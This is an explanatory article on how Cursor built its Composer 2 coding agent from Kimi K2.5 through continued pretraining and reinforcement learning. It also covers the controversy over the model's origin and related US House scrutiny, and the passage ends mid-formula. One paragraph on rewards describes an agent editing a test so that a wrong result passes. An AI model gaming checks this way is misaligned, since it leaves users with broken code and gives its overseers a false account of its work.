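# How Cursor Trained Composer 2: Continued Pretraining and Reinforcement Learning on Long Coding Tasks

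## What is Composer 2, and what ideas does its training rest on?

Composer 2 is a large language model for programming that Cursor, an American software company, released on 19 March 2026 to users of its AI-assisted code editor. It works as an agent. A developer describes a bug or a feature in a sentence or two, and the model searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it has a result. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model whose weights (the numbers that determine a network's behaviour) the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Cursor trained that model further on code, then had it practise software tasks and reinforced the better attempts.

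Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the Cursor editor, is usually called Cursor too. The Decoder reported that its annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million to about $500 million in the first half of 2025, and that its customers by then included Stripe, Spotify and OpenAI. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the editor became Grok Build at the end of November. All the work on Composer 2 was done before both events.

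*Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor's launch post, called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to the company's first continued pretraining run, a further round of the basic training that every language model goes through. Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, and says it can solve problems requiring hundreds of actions. The company gave no success rate for such problems, so the claim could mean that the model solves them routinely or only occasionally. On CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, up from its predecessor's 44.2. Cursor also offered a faster-served option, Composer 2 Fast, and made it the default.

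The first Composer came out with version 2.0 of the editor on 29 October 2025, as Willison (2025) noted in *Composer*. Composer 1.5 followed on 9 February 2026, the date of the company's post in TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). For that version, Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a digest of the company's announcement. Cursor thus improved both early models through reinforcement learning, without continued pretraining. Composer 2 added continued pretraining less than six weeks after Composer 1.5. Composer 2.5, which shipped on 18 May 2026 according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), starts from Kimi K2.5 again, with harder tasks and some new learning methods. It was still the newest Composer on Cursor's *Composer* product page in early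 December 2026.

Composer 2 differs from Composer 1.5 in its starting model as well as its continued pretraining, which complicates the claim in the launch post. Composer 1 was in use before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, and Composer 1.5 shared Composer 1's pretrained model, so neither was built on K2.5. Comparing 1.5 with 2 therefore does not show how much each change contributed.

### Predicting the next token

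A small example will help explain the ideas that follow. In an online shop, a discount code worth 10 dollars takes 20 dollars off the total because `cart.py` and `checkout.py` both subtract the discount, when only one should. A developer types "total is wrong when I use a discount code" and leaves the agent to find and fix the bug.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The line `return price - discount` might make four of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on text consists of showing the model real text, checking how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and nudging the weights so that this probability rises. The standard measure of error is the average negative log-likelihood, or loss. For a text of *N* tokens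 *t*₁ to *t*ₙ and a model with weights θ:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of the line above probabilities of 0.8, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, the loss is about 0.60, and the perplexity is about 1.83. Loosely, this is the uncertainty of choosing between slightly fewer than two equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every token in the line a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

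Different models split the same text into different tokens, so their per-token perplexities are not directly comparable. Adding up the negative log-likelihoods over the whole text avoids this problem because the total covers the same characters for every model. The Cursor Research Team used this method to compare candidate models on Cursor's own code, as it explains in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main public account of how Cursor trained Composer 2.

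Pretraining is next-token prediction on a huge and varied body of text, starting from random weights. A model gets most of its knowledge this way, from English grammar to the usual layout of a shopping cart program. Continued pretraining keeps the same objective and loss, but it starts from weights that are already good and uses a narrower mix of text, in Cursor's case mostly code. The aim is to shift the model's knowledge. After training on far more code, the model should assign a higher probability to the subtraction in `checkout.py` if the program needs it there, and a lower probability if it does not.

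Supervised fine-tuning also uses next-token prediction, but on examples of the behaviour a developer wants, such as a request with a good solution or a full transcript of someone tracking down a bug. It teaches format and habits quickly, but the loss rewards resemblance to the example. If the transcript removes the subtraction from `checkout.py`, a model that would remove it from `cart.py` scores badly, even though either fix would work equally well. The examples also rarely show the model how to recover from its own mistakes.

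Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of them. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and uses 32 billion of them, roughly 3 per cent, for any one token. The computation per token is therefore closer to that of a much smaller model, although all the weights must still be held in memory. The model also has a context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. This limit is seldom pressing for a chatbot, but it is for an agent, because every file the agent opens and every error message it gets back takes up room.

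### From a text predictor to an agent

A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to turn some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Composer 2's tools can read and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), search the web, and search the codebase for an exact string or by meaning. The harness forms the prompt by combining the developer's request with general instructions, the format for tool calls, information about recent files and the user's earlier messages.

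In the shop, the agent might begin by searching for the word "discount", which appears in two files. It opens both and runs the existing tests, which all pass because none of them covers discount codes. So it writes and runs a test with a 100-dollar basket and a 10-dollar code. The total should be 90, but it comes out as 80. The agent deletes the subtraction in `checkout.py` and runs the tests again, and they pass. This complete attempt, from prompt to final state, is called a rollout, and it took six actions. Rollouts on Composer 2's harder tasks follow the same process but take hundreds of actions.

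The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts this in symbols. There is an environment, consisting of a codebase and an isolated container in which code can run. There is a prompt *x*. The agent produces actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T, each containing one or more tool calls, and the environment returns responses *y*₁, …, *y*_T. In the example *x* contains the complaint about the total, *a*₁ is the search, *y*₁ is the list of matching lines, and *T* is 6. Each action is a sample from a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action in the light of everything that came before. Call that history *h*ᵢ. It starts as the prompt alone and grows by one action and one response at each step:

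$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_i), \qquad h_1 = x, \qquad h_{i+1} = (h_i, a_i, y_i)$$

The policy is not a second model. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is just the product of the next-token probabilities of those tokens. The θ here is the same θ as in the loss formula, and this is why training on plain text can be expected to matter for an agent at all. The probability of a whole rollout is then

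$$P_\theta(a_1, y_1, \ldots, a_T, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)\; P(y_i \mid h_i, a_i)$$

The weights appear only in the first factor, so training can change how likely the agent is to write a test before editing anything, but not what the test then prints.

Each rollout then receives a reward, a number that scores it. Cursor bases the reward on whether the code is correct, succinct and consistent with good engineering practice. Reinforcement learning changes θ to raise the expected reward over many tasks. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the update makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply an example transcript, and a fix in `cart.py` can receive as high a reward as a fix in `checkout.py`.

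That freedom comes with less feedback than next-token prediction, which gives the model a right answer at every token. A reward arrives only once, after what may be hundreds of actions, and does not indicate which of them helped. Cursor came to see this as a growing problem, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls the final reward "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". The reward also has to measure the right thing. If it depends only on passing tests, an agent can earn it by editing the new test to expect 80 dollars, even though the shop's customers will still get the wrong total.

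The formal description simplifies the practice in two ways. It treats the final state of the environment as the result of a rollout. This fits a bug fix, but when a user asks how the code works, which Cursor lists among the model's common uses, the result is the answer itself. The formal description also conditions every action on the complete history, but on a long task that history outgrows the context window, and the model has to continue from a summary it has written.

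### The order of training, and the principle behind it

Cursor describes the pipeline as two phases. The first, continued pretraining, spends most of its computation on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, mainly of code. A shorter stretch at about 256,000 tokens adapts the model to long contexts, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on targeted coding tasks follows. The second phase is large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble what Cursor's users ask for, and Cursor serves the resulting model. Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an account on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

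Continued pretraining comes first because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so if no attempt in a group finds the second subtraction, the model has no better attempt to learn from. Continued pretraining is supposed to supply the knowledge that makes a first success likely.

Composer 2's training follows one principle throughout, that the conditions of training should match the conditions of use. The Cursor Research Team calls it a core tenet to imitate users' real problems as closely as possible, to "minimize train-test mismatch". Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes reinforcement learning in realistic Cursor sessions, with the tools and harness of the deployed model. Cursor had already described giving the first Composer model its production search and editing tools during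 training in its October 2025 announcement, *Composer*, and Robinson (2025) equally emphasized realistic environments in a conference talk, *Building Cursor Composer*.

A mismatch between training and the real editor would hurt the agent's performance. Suppose the search tool returned every match during training but only the first 20 in the real editor. An agent that had learned to search once and trust the list could fix `cart.py`, miss `checkout.py`, and report success. Small differences like this add up over hundreds of actions, since each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Cursor does sometimes make training differ from the product on purpose, by checking tool inputs more strictly or removing a tool, where it expects better habits to result.

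Cursor's researchers also argue for specialising on the grounds that a network's weights have finite capacity, all of which is best devoted to software engineering in Cursor. The argument appears in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, with Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that hosted the model during reinforcement learning. It fits Composer 2 less neatly because the model starts from a network that Moonshot had already trained on a great deal besides code. The argument for training the model for the harness it will run in is stronger, and Cursor is unusually well placed to do this because it owns the editor and largely limits the Composer models to its own products. Willison found no way to call Composer 1 directly from other software, and Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products. A company that sells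 its model for general use cannot know which tools the model will be given. However, because Composer is fitted so closely to Cursor's harness, results obtained there are weaker evidence of how the model would perform in another.

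## Which model did Cursor start from, and how did that become known?

Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model from Moonshot AI that takes in text, images and video. Moonshot had built K2.5 from Kimi K2-Base, a text-only model from July 2025, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an account on DeepLearning.AI. It continued the pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*. Cursor's continued pretraining was therefore at least the second round for the same network.

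In its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot describes the weights it released as a "post-trained" checkpoint, meaning that the model had already learned to follow instructions and use tools. The launch post advertises a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500 tool calls in total. If Cursor started from the open-source checkpoint, as Handy AI reports, it started from a working agent, even though it calls Kimi K2.5 its base model, a term that usually suggests a model trained only to predict text. In that case, some of Composer 2's skill at long tasks may come from Moonshot's training.

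### Experts, attention and context

Every token passes through 61 layers in sequence. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In one layer, the feed-forward part is a single ordinary network. In the other 60, it consists of 384 experts, of which the router picks 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses.

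The model card, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, gives enough detail to work out where the parameters are. A list of 7,168 numbers represents each token, and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. An expert of this type contains three weight matrices of that size, so

$$3 \times 7168 \times 2048 \approx 44 \text{ million parameters per expert}$$

$$60 \times 384 \times 44 \text{ million} \approx 1.01 \text{ trillion}, \qquad 60 \times (8+1) \times 44 \text{ million} \approx 24 \text{ billion}$$

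The 384 selectable experts in each layer account for nearly all of the 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token uses about 24 billion expert parameters, and attention and other shared components bring the total to 32 billion. According to Lockwood's technical notes, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot ships the selectable experts at four bits per weight. Even at that size, they take up about 500 gigabytes.

Attention also takes a lot of memory. To look back at earlier tokens, a model stores a key (which later tokens match against) and a value (the information they retrieve) for every token, once for each attention head. Kimi K2.5 has 64 heads, with 192 numbers in each key and 128 in each value, so storing them in full would take 20,480 numbers per token in every layer. It instead uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, plus a short one for the token's position, and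 reconstructs the keys and values from those. For a full context window of 256K tokens, at two bytes per number, this cuts the stored data from roughly 650 gigabytes to under 20. A server can therefore hold many sessions at once, even when each agent has dozens of files open.

The model's position encoding covers 4,096 tokens, and a technique called YaRN extends it by a factor of 64 to reach the 256K window, as Lockwood notes.

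### Three tests that did not settle the choice

Before training, the Cursor Research Team compared several open models, including Kimi K2.5 and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek (V3.2) and Zhipu (GLM-5). An appendix to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes three tests.

FreshBench tests a model's programming knowledge without letting it look anything up. Cursor searched earlier Composer sessions for moments when the agent had to read a library's source code or search the web before continuing. The team turned these into questions and had a web-searching agent validate the answers. For the online shop, a question might be whether a payment library expects amounts in dollars or in cents. Answering correctly from memory saves the agent a search, but acting on a wrong answer adds a bug. Because the questions come from gaps in the older Composers' knowledge, the test is harder for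 any candidate with the same gaps.

In the state-tracking test, the model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits. An agent partway through a long task has a similar problem when its context holds an old copy of `checkout.py` and every change since, and it has to work out what the file looks like now. Cursor built the test from its own codebase and modeled it on LoCoDiff, a public benchmark. The score is the average distance, in characters, between the model's version and the correct one, because the team had found plain accuracy too sensitive to single-character errors.

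For the last test, Cursor added up each model's negative log-likelihood over its private codebase, which the candidates should not have seen in training.

| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81M |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75M |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11M |

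Kimi K2.5 beat GLM-5 on every test, but DeepSeek V3.2 beat Kimi K2.5 on two of the three by clear margins. DeepSeek's loss on Cursor's code was about 15 per cent lower than Kimi's. The loss can be treated as the size of the smallest file into which a model could compress the code. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, dividing it by ln 2 gives that size in bits, which is equivalent to about 2.1 megabytes for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.5 megabytes for Kimi K2.5.

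Cursor says it chose Kimi for its "general strong performance" and for other considerations, such as its efficiency in Cursor's infrastructure. Elsewhere in the report, Cursor mentions inference performance, meaning how fast and cheaply a model runs. It does not say how much weight it gave any of these factors. The scores alone favour Kimi only if FreshBench counts for more than the other two tests together, so efficiency was probably the deciding factor.

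A base model's efficiency might matter because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate an enormous amount of text. A faster model gets more practice for the same money and is cheaper to serve afterwards. Cursor published no speed comparison, so any explanation of what made Kimi efficient is partly guesswork. Possible factors are that its attention works the same way in every layer, which simplifies the software, and that Fireworks AI could host it for the reinforcement learning.

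Continued pretraining could also shrink DeepSeek V3.2's lead on Cursor's code, since that stage lowers the loss on which the lead was measured. However, in an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor found that a lower loss before reinforcement learning went with a higher reward after it, which seems to favour DeepSeek. That experiment compared versions of a single model, and the relationship may not hold between different models.

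Cursor also ran the knowledge and state-tracking tests on closed models, and the results give some reason to trust FreshBench more than the state-tracking test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model on CursorBench in Cursor's report, came first on FreshBench with 92.5 per cent. But its average distance in state tracking was 103, worse than any of the three candidates', while Google's lighter Gemini 3 Flash averaged 27. State tracking is therefore a poor guide to a coding agent's overall ability. Cursor does not make this argument, but it would help to justify the choice of Kimi.

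Cursor deliberately ignored how well each candidate already worked as a coding agent, because it found such benchmarks less predictive of the final result. Reinforcement learning can drastically change how an agent behaves. Practice can correct a bad habit, such as failing to fix the discount bug because the model never runs the tests, but it supplies missing knowledge much more slowly, such as knowledge of a payment library the model has never come across.

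CursorBench scores give this reasoning some support. GLM-5 scored 42.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, so a choice based on agent scores would have favoured GLM-5, yet Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 to 61.3. However, Cursor reports a full training run only for Kimi K2.5. The same training might have taken GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2 just as far, or further.

### How the origin came out

When Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, its launch post credited the improvement to continued pretraining but did not name the model Cursor had started from. The same day, according to techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), a developer posting on X as @fynnso shared a screenshot of a response from Cursor's servers. It showed a model identifier containing the string `kimi-k2p5-rl`, which is easy to read as Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning.

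Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed it on X: "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" He added that Cursor would do full pretraining in the future. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the launch post had not mentioned Kimi and promised to be clearer about origins in later announcements, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

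In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that its model provided the foundation for Composer 2. It added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". This answers the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission, but the statement does not give the terms of the partnership, including whether Cursor had to credit Kimi.

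Credit matters here because Moonshot publishes the weights under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* summarises the modified terms as free use, including commercial use, with attribution. A company relying on the public licence alone could owe Moonshot a credit, and the launch post gave none. But a separate agreement can replace those terms, and the terms of the one in this case are not public, so the omission may or may not have been a breach. Moonshot, the party with standing to complain, congratulated Cursor.

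The stronger complaint is that Cursor was not candid with customers. The launch post did not tell businesses whose model was processing their code. The technical report names Kimi K2.5 and lists the alternatives, but its authors were still consulting references on 24 March, five days after the launch and after the screenshot had circulated. Two committees of the US House of Representatives later wrote that the origin "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and the dates support this.

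### A quarter of the compute

Robinson's defence of Composer 2 included a number. Robinson put Kimi K2.5's share of the total compute at roughly a quarter and ascribed the remainder to Cursor's training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. Taken at face value, this means that Cursor spent three times as much as had gone into the base:

$$\frac{C_{\text{base}}}{C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{Cursor}}} \approx \frac{1}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_{\text{Cursor}} \approx 3\,C_{\text{base}}$$

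That is a lot of computation. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For the 15 trillion tokens that turned Kimi K2-Base into Kimi K2.5, this gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Three times this is about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a network of the same size on another 45 trillion tokens. If the base's share also includes the original pretraining of Kimi K2-Base, as it arguably should, Cursor's part must be even larger. Outsiders cannot check the claim because Cursor's technical report gives neither a token count nor total GPU hours. It is also unclear whether "compute" means operations, GPU hours or money. The distinction matters because Cursor did much of its arithmetic in four-bit and eight-bit formats, which modern chips process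 faster.

Handy AI puts Cursor's own share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85 per cent. If Cursor counted the same way both times, it used about 5.7 times the base's compute on the newer model, nearly double what it used on Composer 2. Composer 2.5 still depends on Moonshot just as much, since it starts from the same weights. The base's share is smaller only because Cursor added more training.

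A share of compute also doesn't indicate where a model's abilities come from. Reinforcement learning gets much less feedback per token than next-token prediction, and much of its compute goes into generating attempts. The same amount of compute therefore generally teaches the model fewer facts, though it may teach useful behaviour that no text contains. The updates are also small. After each step, Cursor's record of the changes to a trillion parameters compressed to a few gigabytes. Many such steps can add up to a very different agent, as the gain on CursorBench suggests, but the amount of compute doesn't measure how different it is.

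Credit for Composer 2's ability can't be divided in these proportions either. Without Moonshot's training, Cursor would have had few successful attempts to reinforce, and without Cursor's, the model would have stayed at 36.0 on CursorBench. Robinson's figure is good evidence that Cursor did much more than rename Kimi K2.5, but very weak evidence that three-quarters of Composer 2's ability is Cursor's work.

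### The pressure to move away from Kimi

Cursor's choice of a Chinese base model soon became a political problem. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China Select Committee opened a joint investigation and sent letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's parent company, Anysphere. In its announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, the China committee raised the concern that Chinese developers were using fraudulent accounts to train their models on the output of American ones. John Moolenaar, who chairs that committee, told Semafor that the models the two companies used "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

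The committees published their findings on 20 November. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it and rename it, and that the resulting products carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 fit that description well at launch. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all of the model's weights, which could have removed any such tendency or left it intact, so only tests of Composer 2 itself could show whether it has one.

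Citing geopolitical risk, Anysphere told the two committees it would look into giving up Chinese open-weight models, according to a passage of the committees' report quoted in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). This is a weak commitment, because the company had made no decision and set no timetable, as *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) noted, and Cursor had announced no replacement.

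Replacing the base model would be expensive because Cursor would have to repeat both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Everything those stages added to Composer 2 consists of changes to Kimi's weights, which Cursor cannot simply transfer to a network with a different design. Cursor could reuse the tasks, the environments, the reward and most of the training software, but it would have to pay for the compute again.

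There is also no equally strong American model to download. All three candidates in Cursor's published comparison were Chinese. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. The committees recommend a national effort to build an open American alternative, and they want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work. If that ban became law, its effect on Cursor would depend largely on whether a model like Composer 2 still counts as Chinese-developed after so much further training in the United States.

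SpaceX bought Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Constantin, and the two companies have since worked together on SpaceX's Grok models. Cursor has also been working with SpaceXAI, the group's AI business, on a larger model trained from scratch. Such a model would deliver the full pretraining that Robinson promised in March and would not need Moonshot's weights, which Composer 2.5 still does.

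## What did continued pretraining add?

Continued pretraining probably made Composer 2 a better agent, but nobody outside Cursor can say by how much. Cursor hasn't published a version of Composer 2 without this stage, and its one experiment on the question used a much smaller model. Other researchers, who usually call the stage mid-training, have run more controlled tests, and most found that it helps.

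### Three phases

Cursor used most of the computation on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, enough to hold dozens of short source files. The model learns most of its new knowledge in this phase. The moderate length saves computation, because attention compares each token with every earlier one in the sequence. The dimensions of Kimi K2.5's attention imply that a token in a 256K sequence takes nearly four times as much computation, on average, as a token in a 32K sequence.

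A shorter phase followed, on sequences of about 256,000 tokens. Kimi K2.5 could already handle that length, so the phase probably served to preserve the ability. Models can lose it quickly when they train on shorter text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening to one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which had a context window of one million tokens. After the model trained on 25 billion tokens in sequences of 256K, its full-length score on RULER, a test of long-context ability, fell from 79.9 to 33.0. About 9 billion tokens of long-context training then raised it to 81.0. If Kimi K2.5 behaves similarly, a short phase was enough to preserve its long-context ability.

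The last phase was a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on targeted coding tasks. Cursor does not explain its purpose, but source files contain no user requests or tool calls, so a model that has just trained on many of them may have become worse at handling both. Examples of solved tasks would restore those skills, so that the model's first attempts in reinforcement learning are usable. Very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, which is a reason to keep the phase brief. Singhal and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect, and they saw it in their own training.

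### What Cursor disclosed

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained on NVIDIA B300 chips with the AdamW optimizer and did the arithmetic in MXFP8, an eight-bit number format. During this stage it also trained extra prediction layers that make the finished model faster to serve. Cursor did not disclose the number of tokens, the data sources and their proportions, the compute used, or the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

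Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that continued pretraining was "almost sort of pre-training scale" and that the mix included web data. The host, Sonya Huang, suggested that Cursor could train at this scale because so much code passes through its product. Cassano agreed but did not say which data Cursor had used.

For similar stages, Singhal and colleagues list about 150 billion tokens for Kimi-Dev, 1.55 trillion for GLM-5 and trillions for Qwen3-Coder-Next. They also place Composer 2 among models that used hundreds of billions, but they cite only Cursor's report, which gives no count.

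Robinson said that Cursor supplied three-quarters of the total compute, which by a rough calculation implies at least 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations for all of Cursor's training. Training on a trillion tokens at a context length of 32K would take about 3 × 10²³ operations, including attention, so continued pretraining would have needed roughly 14 trillion tokens to account for half of Cursor's share. Either continued pretraining was far larger than most comparable stages, reinforcement learning took most of Cursor's compute, or Robinson was measuring compute in something other than operations.

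Cursor does report how the loss changed. On the company's own codebase, it fell "log-linearly" over the run. In the usual sense of the term, this means that each multiplication of the training tokens *D* by the same factor lowers the loss by the same amount:

$$L(D) \approx a - b\,\log_{10} D$$

To use invented numbers, suppose the loss is 0.70 after 10 billion tokens and 0.65 after 100 billion. It would then reach 0.60 after a trillion. The first drop of 0.05 takes 90 billion tokens and the second takes 900 billion. More training keeps lowering the loss, but each further drop of 0.05 takes ten times as many tokens as the last, so at some point the compute is better used on something else, which for Cursor was reinforcement learning.

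### Knowledge first, correctness later

Cassano says that during continued pretraining the model learns about code libraries, common code patterns and the world in general. It learns to write code, but not necessarily correct code. Cursor tries to train on code that is mostly correct, but the model cannot tell which parts are wrong. If a shop's program in the training data subtracts a discount twice, next-token prediction trains the model to predict the second subtraction. The model learns to write code that works, call tools properly and find its way around the environment during reinforcement learning. Cassano says continued pretraining creates "a wider distribution" of possible behaviour for reinforcement learning to sharpen.

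Experiments elsewhere support this division of labour. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they controlled everything the models had seen. The problems had different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to it. At 1 per cent it could, even though all the examples in that setting were of the simplest kind. By analogy, a modest number of examples of an unfamiliar code library may be enough for reinforcement learning to extend a coding agent's skills to it.

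### The Qwen experiment

Cursor's own evidence comes from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Cursor applied its continued pretraining recipe to this model at three levels of compute, increasing by a constant factor. Each checkpoint then went through supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset and the same reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints with lower loss after fine-tuning had higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

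The technical report concludes that loss is "indeed predictive of downstream RL performance". Rush makes a stronger claim in Cursor's summary, describing better base knowledge as "reliably translating into a better agent".

Three points are weak support for the word "reliably." If loss and reward were unrelated, three checkpoints would still line up in the expected order one time in six. Cursor reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the reward varies by chance. All three checkpoints also received some continued pretraining, so the experiment does not measure the difference between some and none.

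The design cannot separate lower loss from more training either, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss was also trained on the most code. The result is decent evidence that more training with Cursor's recipe helps, but much weaker evidence that, of two different recipes, the one with lower loss would produce the better model.

The comparison also used a fixed number of steps, so a checkpoint with more knowledge may simply start ahead, and the others might catch up in a longer run. Only longer runs would show whether an early lead shrinks at the very large scale Cursor used for Composer 2's reinforcement learning, or grows because the extra knowledge brings harder tasks within reach.

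It is also unclear how well the result carries over to Kimi K2.5, which has about 35 times as many parameters. A larger model may have already learned most of what it could from the code. But Kimi is also more general than Qwen3-Coder, which already specialized in coding, so Kimi may have had more to learn. The published scores cannot settle this, because Composer 2's 25-point gain over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench combines the effects of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

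### Is loss the right thing to measure?

Two models with the same average loss can differ in how much they learn from reinforcement learning, because the average hides how their chances of success vary between tasks. Suppose one model gives a correct solution a probability of 0.1 on each of two tasks, while a second model gives it a probability of 1 on the first task and 0.01 on the second. Both have an average negative log-likelihood of about 2.3. If each model makes 16 attempts per task, the first model has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success on any given task, and nearly always has some failures to compare it with. The second model always succeeds on the first task, so it has no failures there to learn from, and it has only a 15 per cent chance of any success on the second task.

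Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned this idea into a theory. For a data distribution π that contains good responses and a model π̂ trained on it, they define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of responses to which the model gives at most 1/*N* of the probability they have in the data. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about *N* attempts and keeps the best. A low loss guarantees reasonable coverage, but the guarantee weakens as responses get longer, so it is of little use for rollouts of hundreds of actions. In their experiments on a graph problem, coverage sometimes got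 worse while the model's predictions kept improving on average.

The theory supports Cursor's approach more than this may suggest, since its main result is that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) likewise found that small models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better after fine-tuning, though in some cases they did worse.

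Singhal and colleagues tested the measure Cursor uses, loss on unseen repositories. They trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model the same size as Cursor's Qwen, on up to 500 billion tokens of mostly software-engineering data. They measured the loss using Cursor's method, with a few changes such as ordering the files by their dependencies. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint in the same way and tested it on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent fixes real bugs from open-source projects.

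| Mid-training tokens | Loss on repositories (bits per byte) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.228 | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| 500 billion | 0.217 | 64.5% | 62.8% |

Every measure improved with more training, as in Cursor's experiment. But the loss fell by about the same amount in each of the two intervals, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 3.4 points in the first and 0.4 in the second. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the second gain was larger. Singhal and colleagues concluded that loss and similar measures did not track the final results closely enough to guide their decisions, so they used short fine-tuning runs instead.

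It may help to measure the loss on different text. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, took successful rollouts by strong agents and reran each task's tests after every change to the code. This identified the decisive step, the first one after which the tests pass. In the online shop, it would be the edit that deletes the second subtraction. They then measured how much probability a base model gives to that action *y*, in view of everything that came before it:

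$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{\text{bytes in } y}\sum_{j \in y} \log_2 p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

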